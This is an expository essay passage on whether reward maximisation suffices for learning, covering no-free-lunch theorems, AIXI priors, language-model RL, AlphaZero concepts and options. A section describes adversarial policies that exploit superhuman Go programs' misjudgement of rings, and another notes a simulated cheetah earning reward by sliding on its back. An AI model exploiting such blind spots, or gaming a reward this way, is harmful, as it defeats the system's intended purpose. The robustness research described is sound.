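Suppose nuts differ in five yes-or-no features, such as whether the shell is smooth. That gives 32 kinds, each either good or bad to eat. A squirrel has tried 20 of them. Each of the other 12 could be good or bad, so 2¹² = 4,096 possible worlds fit everything the squirrel knows. Any untried kind is good in half of these worlds. If all the worlds are equally likely, the squirrel's guesses about untried kinds will be right half the time on average, whatever method it uses.

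The computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. In one version, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives another version, in which, for any given level of error, every learning algorithm has that error in the same number of possible situations.

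Scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some data and picking the method that predicts it best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows that picking the method that predicts the held-back data worst would perform just as well on average over all possible problems. Hardly any scientist would do this, so scientists must be assuming something about which problems the world contains.

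Similar theorems apply to search, which is closer to what an agent does when it looks for a policy with a high return. Suppose a squirrel is looking for the best of three branches in a row, which hold 1, 2 and 3 nuts in some order. It checks the left branch, then the right, then the middle. If all six orders are equally likely, it takes an average of two checks to find the 3 nuts, and so does any other search that never checks a branch twice. But if the number of nuts always rises towards the sunny end of the row, which is equally likely to be the left or the right, only two orders are possible. The squirrel's search then takes 1.5 checks on average, while one that starts in the middle takes 2.5.

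In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint consider sets of equally likely problems. All search methods perform equally well on average over such a set if and only if it contains every rearrangement of each problem's values, as the set of all six orders of three values does. The paper reports that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property.

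### How far a taste for simplicity goes

Real data usually has patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures how patterned data is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the list itself. The chance that a random string can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits. The no-free-lunch theorems treat all data sets as equally likely, so they assume a world with almost no patterns to learn.

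Goldblum and colleagues found that real data sets are highly compressible and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks generalised well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their errors. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with simple rules, and even untrained language models with random parameters showed some bias towards simple sequences. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can handle a wide range of problems.

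*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise calls it absurd to assume that all data sets are equally likely in real situations. Wolpert replies that showing that the world is not uniform isn't enough to determine which algorithm to use. The squirrel that starts in the middle also lives in a wood with a pattern, but that pattern makes its search worse. A preference for short programs is also an assumption about the world, even if a very successful one.

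These positions are compatible. The theorems show that a learner needs some bias, and the experiments suggest that a fairly general one is enough to learn a great deal. This helps the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because an engineer can supply a general bias without encoding anything about nuts or lions. But most of the evidence comes from learners that receive a fixed set of data. An agent chooses what data to collect, so a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the data that would correct that prior.

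### AIXI and the river

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal reward maximiser called AIXI in 2000. It works as follows:

1. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate.
2. It gives each environment ν a starting weight w(ν), usually 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. After each observation, it raises the weights of environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
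4. It chooses its actions to maximise its expected return, averaged over all the environments with these weights.

If V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π in environment ν, AIXI initially looks for the policy with the highest value of

w(ν₁)V(π, ν₁) + w(ν₂)V(π, ν₂) + w(ν₃)V(π, ν₃) + …

No real computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is useful for testing the reward-only account because nobody can blame its failures on a lack of memory or a poor algorithm.

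The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts, this matters little, since changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for AIXI. One of their constructions, the dogmatic prior, gives high weight to an environment where the agent receives zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen policy.

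Suppose a squirrel lives on one side of a river, where it earns a reward of 0.3 a day. On the other side it would earn 0.9. It gives a weight of 0.1 to the truth and 0.9 to a world that is identical except that any squirrel that crosses the river gets nothing for the rest of its life. On average, its expected daily rewards are:

- if it stays, 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.3
- if it crosses, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09

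So the squirrel stays on its side of the river. What it observes the next day is equally likely in both worlds, because they differ only in what happens to squirrels that cross. The weights therefore remain 0.1 and 0.9 however long the squirrel lives, and at every moment it is correctly maximising its expected reward. It will cross only if its own side becomes so poor that it expects a reward of less than 0.09 a day there.

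Leike and Hutter prove that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy for as long as that policy's expected future reward stays above a chosen threshold, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. In one example, AIXI receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but with a suitable dogmatic prior it predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

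Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, works when AIXI has a fixed lifetime. For example, a remote control might have two buttons whose functions may secretly swap before each press. If every pattern of swaps over the agent's lifetime is equally likely, neither button is a better choice, so every policy has the same expected return and AIXI has no reason to prefer one.

Both priors give some weight to the true environment and to every other computable one, but the agent doesn't explore enough for the evidence to overcome them. "Reward is enough" concerns behaviour that maximises reward in a given environment, and an agent that knew its environment would not need a prior. If the agent has to discover its environment, it can only maximise its average reward over the possibilities, weighted by its prior. Two ideal agents with the same reward, environment and experience so far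 may therefore behave completely differently because their priors differ.

The result also affects a well-known definition of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg proposed in 2007, which measures an agent by its average return over all computable environments, weighted by such a prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI scores close to the minimum under some priors, and that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a prior under which it scores close to the maximum.

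There are several ways to limit the harm from a bad prior. A very short-sighted agent ignores threats about the future, and AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about its next reward. A bad prior also does less lasting damage in certain environments where the agent can always recover from mistakes and its horizon keeps growing. Researchers can also make an agent explore more than it would from its prior alone. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually does well on average whichever prior it starts with, but only by taking actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. It may also end up in a trap where even the best policy earns very little reward.

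Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is artificial, and nobody has found evidence that ordinary learning algorithms contain anything so extreme. One could require the prior to use a more natural programming language, but Leike and Hutter report that attempts to define a natural one have failed. The squirrel's fear of rivers would be sensible if most rivers did drown squirrels. An agent can't tell a useful fear from a harmful one without taking a risk, so it helps if the agent's prior already includes the right fears.

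### Fitness as the source of the prior

Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, though they expect learned knowledge to matter more in richer environments and longer lives. They say innate knowledge differs from every other ability they discuss because it comes before experience, so an agent cannot learn it.

A newborn gazelle's reward may explain why it needs to run from lions, but Silver and his co-authors concede that nothing in its life taught it to do so. They attribute this behaviour to evolution. They suggest that maximising reproductive success may explain a newborn baby's brain, while learning from an internal reward explains how that brain becomes an adult's.

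Zador thinks animals owe many of their abilities to evolution. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by the other species still digs like its biological parents. Zador argues that innate abilities help a species compete. If two species eventually perform equally well, but one starts at 98 per cent of its adult performance and the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn, the first will usually outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is useful when the surroundings change too fast for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it must learn where the local fruit grows.

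Innate abilities and learning often work together. Rats have cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, that map their surroundings by becoming active in particular places. The tendency to form this map appears the first time a young rat explores outside its nest, but the map's content depends on where the rat goes.

Innate knowledge has to fit into the genome, which is far too small to describe a human brain connection by connection. Zador's estimate is as follows:

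| Quantity | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the human brain | 10¹¹ |
| Connections, at 1,000 per neuron | 10¹⁴ |
| Information needed to specify where one connection goes | 37 bits |
| Information needed for all the connections | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| Capacity of the genome, at 2 bits for each of 3 × 10⁹ letters | 6 × 10⁹ bits |

Listing every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold. The genome of a small worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections could list them all. Zador infers that the human genome instead contains rules for wiring the brain. He calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck and suggests it may be an advantage, because it favours general rules that work in many situations.

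Zador himself describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm whose signal is the number of an individual's offspring. This supports the reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and his co-authors, since maximising one quantity seems to have produced both the prior and the ability to learn. It gives much less support to the learning conjecture. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, but a small amount of information can take an enormous number of attempts to find, like the combination of a safe. Natural selection worked on quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years to find this one. An engineer who wants an agent to learn within one lifetime must either repeat much of that search or get the result from somewhere else.

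Zador also wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach the language or reasoning of a four-year-old. That claim is out of date, but this doesn't weaken his point about prior knowledge, because language models first learn from a large amount of human text.

### What people bring to a video game

People often learn new video games in minutes, while artificial agents have needed millions of actions. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much of this difference comes from what people already know. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, takes a key and opens a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing its structure, reward or shortest route to the door.

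Each version had 120 new players, who received no instructions about the goal. The averages were:

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
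| As with the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, with many decoys that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual knowledge about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

The most general assumptions mattered most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. In the original game, nearly all players took the key before going to the door. When the key and the door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The original game's players had used the key's appearance to guess where the reward was before they had earned any.

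The full game was too large for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with an agent on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the original graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. An agent with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million for either version. The unfamiliar graphics made the game harder for people but made almost no difference to the agent, which had no prior expectations about what it would see.

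Even with unfamiliar graphics, the agent needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. People still knew that things fall and that the left key usually moves a character left, and they may also have had a better way of learning. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The figure of 20 minutes is less certain than the others, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the payment.

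The players' knowledge was a prior only in relation to this game. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, so most of the players must have learned it, from experience or from other people. Silver and his co-authors can therefore say that these results fit their view that an agent learns over one long life, with earlier learning making later learning faster. On that view, the agent was at a disadvantage because it had learned nothing before the game.

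### What reward adds to a language model

Language models start with more human knowledge than any other agents trained on reward. They learn to predict large amounts of text during pretraining, and developers then reward them for solving problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a model's answer with the known solution.

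The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training on examples of good answers. It trained the model with group relative policy optimisation, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, the answers became longer and more accurate. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to stop and reconsider what it had written. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark these points.

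*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes R1 as reasoning through "pure reinforcement learning". This is true in the sense that nobody showed the model worked examples of reasoning after pretraining. But it had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, which includes people solving problems, making mistakes and correcting themselves.

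R1-Zero also mixed languages, and its output was hard to read. DeepSeek connects the mixing with the base model's training in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. The reward for a correct final answer was the same whether the reasoning was in English, Chinese or both, so it did not favor using only one. Pretraining therefore determined the choice of language, much as an agent's inductive biases determine which goal it learns when two goals produce the same reward. To make R1's output easier to read, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of clear reasoning to its training and a reward for keeping to one language.

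Did the reward create this ability to reason, or did it make the model use an ability it already had? Yue and colleagues tried to find out in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves each of them 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

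| Attempts per problem | Average success before training | Average success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. They concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to produce good lines of reasoning that the original models could already produce.

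In the same year, Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improved greatly at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from abilities the models already had from pretraining. The researchers pointed to a habit of reasoning in computer code, which training made more frequent. Other model families gained little from random rewards. A rise in a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless it is compared with the rise from a random reward.

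*ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, suggests that the limit Yue and colleagues found doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. The researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

Success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Answers to the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A model that would need a million attempts to find a proof can't usefully prove the theorem, even though the proof is among its possible outputs.

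The two sets of findings could both be right, because reward can build new abilities from parts the model already has. Suppose a hard problem needs three steps, and the model gets each of them right 1 per cent of the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so it would learn nothing from a short period of training on that problem alone. But if there are easier problems that need only one of the steps, the model will solve these once in 100 attempts and can learn from them. Once it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it will solve the hard problem 51 per cent of the time. Pretraining supplied the steps, and training with reward made them reliable enough to solve a problem the model would almost never have solved before.

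On this account, whether reward "creates" reasoning depends partly on what "creates" means. It matters more for the learning conjecture that these experiments all start with a pretrained model. They can therefore show how much reward can add to human knowledge, but not how far an agent would get without that knowledge.

### Learning the biases from reward

An agent without human text could still get a prior from reward if, as in evolution, one learning process gave the next its starting point. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues built an artificial version of Zador's genome. A large neural network first learns a task. A much smaller network, the "genome", takes the labels of any two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers train the genome to reproduce the large network's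 connections as well as it can, use it to produce a new large network, train that network on the task, and repeat the cycle many times.

The genome can't store every connection, so it has to encode rules instead. In a test with handwritten digits, networks built from a genome 322 times smaller than themselves recognised 94 per cent of the digits before any training of their own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network. The method also worked with reward-based learning. In the video game BeamRider, a network built from a genome about 3,500 times smaller played its first few games almost as well as a trained one.

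In the cheetah experiment, the same reward produced better behaviour when the solution also had to be simple enough to inherit. The researchers rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forwards quickly. Cheetahs that began with random networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Those that began with networks from a genome ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent, the cheetahs from the genome adapted much faster than cheetahs with a complete copy of a trained network, which had to unlearn their earlier behaviour. The genome in this experiment was only about five times smaller than the network.

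Networks that started out more accurate didn't always learn faster. In a test with photographs, the compressed networks began at 76 per cent accuracy rather than 10 per cent, but then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached 76 per cent by ordinary training. A genome adapted to handwritten digits made it slightly harder to learn to recognise clothes. Shuvaev and colleagues also note that in their method, unlike in natural evolution, what each network learns in its lifetime feeds back into its genome.

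In 2025, researchers at DeepMind, including Silver, used machine learning to discover a learning rule. Many agents played in many environments while an outer process adjusted their learning rule to increase the reward they collected. The resulting rule did better than human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari video games, and it also worked well in environments not used to discover it. This is direct evidence that reward can produce some of the biases that critics thought people had to supply.

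Learning biases through an outer process doesn't remove the need for a starting bias. People still chose the agents' networks, the environments and the algorithm for the outer process. Wolpert had considered the idea of learning which algorithms suit the world's problems, and points out that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to this second level of learning too. A rule that worked in the training environments will work elsewhere only if the other environments are similar in the ways the rule depends on. But the starting bias at the outer level may be much more general than the biases the process discovers. Natural selection, for example, produced mice that dig burrows without having any information about burrows built into it.

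### Starting without human data

AlphaZero is the best example of an agent that reached superhuman ability without studying human play. But it had the rules of each game, and few problems outside games come with a complete set of rules.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build agents that learn without human data. Such agents would test the learning conjecture in a way that language models can't, because language models are trained on human text. If an agent starting from a random network developed general abilities in a rich environment, it would show that human text isn't necessary for them. The designers' choice of network and learning algorithm would still be a prior, but probably a far smaller one than a large body of human writing.

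A fair test would also have to keep human knowledge out of the environment. Silver and colleagues count teachers, tools and libraries among the things an agent may meet during its life, but an agent that learned physics from a library would still be learning from human data. A simulated world without people would avoid this, but its builders would have to choose its laws and objects, and the agent might learn only what that world required. If the agent failed, Silver could reasonably say that the world was too simple or the training too short. It would therefore be more informative to compare two agents than to test one. Both would have the same environment and the same amount of computing, but one would start from human text and the other from nothing. If the second agent eventually caught up, pretraining would look like a way to save time, but if the gap kept growing, human text would be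 supplying something that reward was not replacing.

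## Whether reward produces abstraction

An agent that starts without human text also starts without human concepts, so it has to learn which differences in its world matter. A squirrel never sees exactly the same scene twice, and it would learn little if it treated every scene as new. State abstraction means treating different situations as the same, and temporal abstraction means treating a sequence of actions, such as the movements needed to climb a tree, as a single skill.

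The argument that reward produces abstraction starts from Silver and colleagues' claim that a rich world contains far more than any agent can store. If so, an agent does best by keeping the distinctions that affect its return and dropping the rest. An agent that only tries to predict what it sees has no such rule for what to ignore, so it may use much of its memory on details that don't affect its return, such as the movement of leaves.

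### Which differences affect the return

Suppose a squirrel can be at the foot or the top of either an oak or a beech. From the foot, it can climb or cross to the other tree. From the top, it can go down with or without eating a nut first. Eating earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

There are four states, but the squirrel only needs to know how high it is. The formal test for merging states is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. The foot of the oak and the foot of the beech pass this test, and so do the two tops. The squirrel does best by climbing and eating over and over, so with γ = 0.9 the values of the merged states are

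V(top) = 1 + 0.9 × V(foot)

V(foot) = 0.9 × V(top)

which gives 5.26 for the top and 4.74 for the foot. A squirrel that kept all four states apart would do no better.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) applies a similar idea to world models. A Bellman update replaces the value of a state with the average of R + γV(s′), where R is the next reward and s′ the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that crossing leaves the squirrel at the same tree. The error is harmless as long as both trees have the same values, because the real and predicted crossings are then both worth 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26.

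Grimm argues that an agent with limited resources should devote them to models directly useful for planning, and that this principle underlies the success of several programs, including DeepMind's MuZero. Older methods fit a model without regard to its eventual use. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that such a model may therefore represent irrelevant parts of the environment.

Now suppose the acorns go mouldy. Eating in the oak earns −1, while eating in the beech still earns 1.

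| Starting point | Best return with four states | Return with two states, if the squirrel keeps climbing and eating |
|---|---|---|
| Foot of the beech | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Foot of the oak | 4.26 | −4.74 |

If the squirrel is equally likely to start at either tree, the four-state squirrel averages 4.50. A squirrel that acts on height alone averages 0 whatever it does, because each nut it eats is as likely to come from the oak as from the beech. The faulty model is now harmful too, because a squirrel that used it to plan from the foot of the oak would find no way to reach the beech and would choose never to eat again.

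Memory can partly solve this problem. If the squirrel remembers how its last nut tasted, it can cross after one bad acorn, and it averages about 3.64. Without that memory, it has to relearn how to tell the trees apart.

This is another form of the problem of changing priorities, except that the squirrel's goal may not have changed, since it may have wanted nourishing food all along. A richer world would help, as with CoinRun. If acorns sometimes went mouldy, the two tops would not be bisimilar, and the best policy would tell them apart. But a learner can discover the difference only after mould has reduced its reward.

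### Chess concepts that nobody taught

The best evidence that reward can lead to useful abstractions comes from board games. Silver and colleagues point out that Go researchers once treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, while AlphaZero learned to handle all of them by maximising wins. It started with a random network and trained without human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside the network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's activity on each one. They then tried to predict a position's score on a given concept, such as king safety, from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with a hand-written evaluation formula, and the researchers added 116 of their own.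 For comparison, they tried to predict each concept directly from the board. If the network's activity gives a better prediction than the board does, the network has probably computed something related to the concept.

Many concepts became easier to predict from AlphaZero's internal activity after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, the activity after ten layers accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A second training run produced a similar pattern. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who would win depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and piece mobility became important only later.

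After the network had trained for a long time, McGrath and colleagues could predict threats and differences in material better from its early layers than from its late ones. The network may use this information to work out something else and then discard it, or the late layers may store it in a more complicated form. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, were hard to find in any layer.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the concept, because the network might contain something that only correlates with it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They found the direction in the network's activity that corresponded to a strategic theme, pushed the activity further in that direction, and gave AlphaZero puzzles on the theme. It solved more of them, and the improvement was larger for directions that identified the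 theme more accurately. At least some of these concepts therefore influence its moves.

The published version of this work, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), looks for concepts that people don't already have. The researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a direction in the network's internal activations that was stronger throughout the preferred line. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed any they could describe just as well using human games as using AlphaZero's own.

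In one example, White moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

Four grandmasters who have all held world championship titles tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was so small and studying the solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. The study also had no comparison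 group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions.

The same study suggests that self-play is a slow way to acquire an abstraction. In 50 passes over a small set of examples, the weaker version of AlphaZero learned what would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But the examples had to come from a teacher that already had the concept, while AlphaZero first acquired it without one. The studies don't show how much the reward contributed, because AlphaZero's network also learns to copy the choices of a search through possible moves.

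### The rings that Go programs misjudge

In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Strong players therefore have to judge which groups are safe, and safety is an abstraction that covers an enormous number of shapes. Superhuman programs are very good at this for most shapes but make serious mistakes when a group forms a ring.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how to exploit this. The attacking program lets its opponent surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring the opponent has built. The opponent detects the danger too late and loses the whole ring. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without computer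 help.

One might expect this weakness if an agent keeps only the distinctions that affect its return. In self-play, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so rings probably decide very few games, and a program gains almost nothing by judging them correctly. Similarly, the squirrel had little reason to tell the oak from the beech before the acorns went mouldy. If this explanation is right, a program should learn to judge rings once it starts losing games by misjudging them.

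Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this with three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers put another version through nine rounds of training, in which an attacker looked for a new way to win and the defender then learned to stop it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small patches of the board at a time, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer suspected that convolutional networks learn a local rule that fails for large groups.

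They then trained new attackers against each program. In the games below, the defending program searched heavily before every move, with 65,536 simulations.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on positions with rings (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

Practice did help against attacks the programs had already met. The program from the nine rounds usually beat all the earlier attackers, but training the new attacker needed only 26 per cent as much computing as training the defender. All the attackers in the table used rings, but they differed in details such as the size of the ring or of the small group inside it. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, whereas the programs seemed to learn each one separately and not the general idea.

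The transformer failed too, so the convolutional network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with its own strengths and habits, and suggest training against a more varied population. If they are right, the problem is how the programs gather experience, not the use of a reward. The attackers also learned their strategy from a reward for winning.

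The usual defence is that a program which loses to a weak opponent hasn't maximised its return. That defends the reward-is-enough hypothesis but not the learning conjecture. Go has fixed rules, a perfectly accurate reward and unlimited practice games, yet after more than a year of training on rings of stones, KataGo still lacked a concept that amateurs pick up easily.

### Skills that shrink or take over

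Sutton, Precup and Singh, who later wrote "Reward is enough" with Silver, gave temporal abstraction its standard form in 1999. They called a skill an option and defined it by three things:

- the states in which the agent can start it
- the policy the agent follows while it lasts
- the probability of stopping in each state

For example, a squirrel can start the option "go to the oak" anywhere on the ground. It then runs towards the oak and stops on arrival. If an option lasts k steps and ends in state s′, the agent can value it at

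R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

and compare it with other options as if each were a single action.

Options can make a search much shorter. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4³⁰ (about a billion billion) ways to take 30 steps. With four options that last ten steps each, there are only 4³ = 64 ways to cover the same 30 steps.

At first, designers mostly wrote the options themselves or chose the subgoals for them. The option-critic method, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, learns them from the reward. It adjusts both the policies inside the options and the probabilities of stopping so as to increase the return. To decide whether an option o should stop in state s, it calculates

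Q(s, o) − V(s)

where Q(s, o) is the value of carrying on and V(s) is the value of choosing again from all the options. If the difference is negative, the method makes stopping more likely.

Suppose that, halfway to the oak, carrying on with the current option is worth 4.9 and the best alternative is worth 5.0. The difference is −0.1, so the option becomes more likely to stop there. If carrying on is the best choice, the difference is 0, because choosing again would pick the same option. An agent that always chooses the best option therefore never gets a positive difference, and nothing makes stopping less likely. Small errors in the estimates keep making some other option look slightly better, so the options tend to shrink until each lasts a single step.

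Conversely, if the policy inside one option is flexible enough to run to the oak, climb it and eat, the agent can follow that option from start to finish and never use the others. It then learns the task without dividing it into skills.

Neither outcome lowers the highest return an agent can reach on a fixed task, because an agent that chooses every step separately can do anything that an agent with options can do. Options help an agent explore, plan and learn later tasks faster, but the return of the finished policy on the present task doesn't measure these benefits. A squirrel with skills gets the same reward as one that makes the same movements without them.

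As one remedy, Harb, Precup and two colleagues proposed in 2018 giving the agent a small penalty, called a deliberation cost, each time it stops to choose. With a penalty of 0.2, the difference in the example becomes −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the squirrel carries on to the oak. Silver and his co-authors could say that stopping to think already has consequences in the real world, since a lion keeps approaching while the agent decides. This is a good reply for an agent that acts in real time, and it means that reward can favour skills. But the penalty favours long options whether or not they are useful for anything else, and if it is too high, the agent again uses one option for the whole task.

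### Sutton's subproblems

Sutton's research programme gives skills an additional source of feedback. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. On this view, the squirrel should never treat the merger of the two trees as final.

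The company shares its name with OaK (for "options and knowledge"), a design for an agent that Sutton presented in 2025. In outline, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It forms new features, which are ways of describing its situation, and ranks them by how useful they seem.
2. It sets itself a subproblem for each of the best ones, which is to reach a state where that feature is strong.
3. It learns an option that solves each subproblem.
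4. It learns a model of what each option leads to, and plans with these models.
5. It keeps the features and options that prove useful and discards the others.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues had worked out a suitable kind of subproblem in 2022, which they called reward-respecting. While an option runs, the agent still counts its ordinary rewards, and when the option stops, it adds a bonus for the feature. In simplified form, the option maximises the expected value of

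R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ[V(s′) + b·f(s′)]

where f(s′) is the strength of the feature in the final state and b is the size of the bonus.

Suppose the feature is being on a high branch, b is 4, γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, V(s′) is 0. A squirrel can reach the branch in two steps past a hornets' nest, losing 3 on the first step, or in five steps by a safe route. The quick route scores −3 + 0.81 × 4 = 0.24 and the safe one scores 0.59 × 4 = 2.36, so the squirrel learns to take the safe route. If the subproblem ignored ordinary rewards, the quick route would score 3.24, and the squirrel would learn to take it despite getting stung.

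The bonus rewards the option itself for continuing until it reaches the branch and then stopping. The option is therefore less likely to shrink to a single step or expand to cover the whole task, as options did in the option-critic method.

Anyone who adds this bonus concedes part of the objection, which is that maximising the return on the main task is not a good way to learn skills directly. The bonus rewards the squirrel for reaching a high branch even when there is no food on it, and a person wrote the rule that turns features into subproblems. That rule is an inductive bias, though a very general one that contains no knowledge of trees.

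The OaK agent invents its own subproblems and keeps those that help it earn its ordinary reward, so it doesn't need a second ultimate goal. OaK therefore fits Sutton's earlier remark that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution. It fits less well with the learning conjecture. OaK would support that conjecture more strongly if an agent learned from reward how to set its own subproblems, but Sutton presented the design as a vision, and some of its parts still lacked reliable algorithms.

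### Skills from prediction

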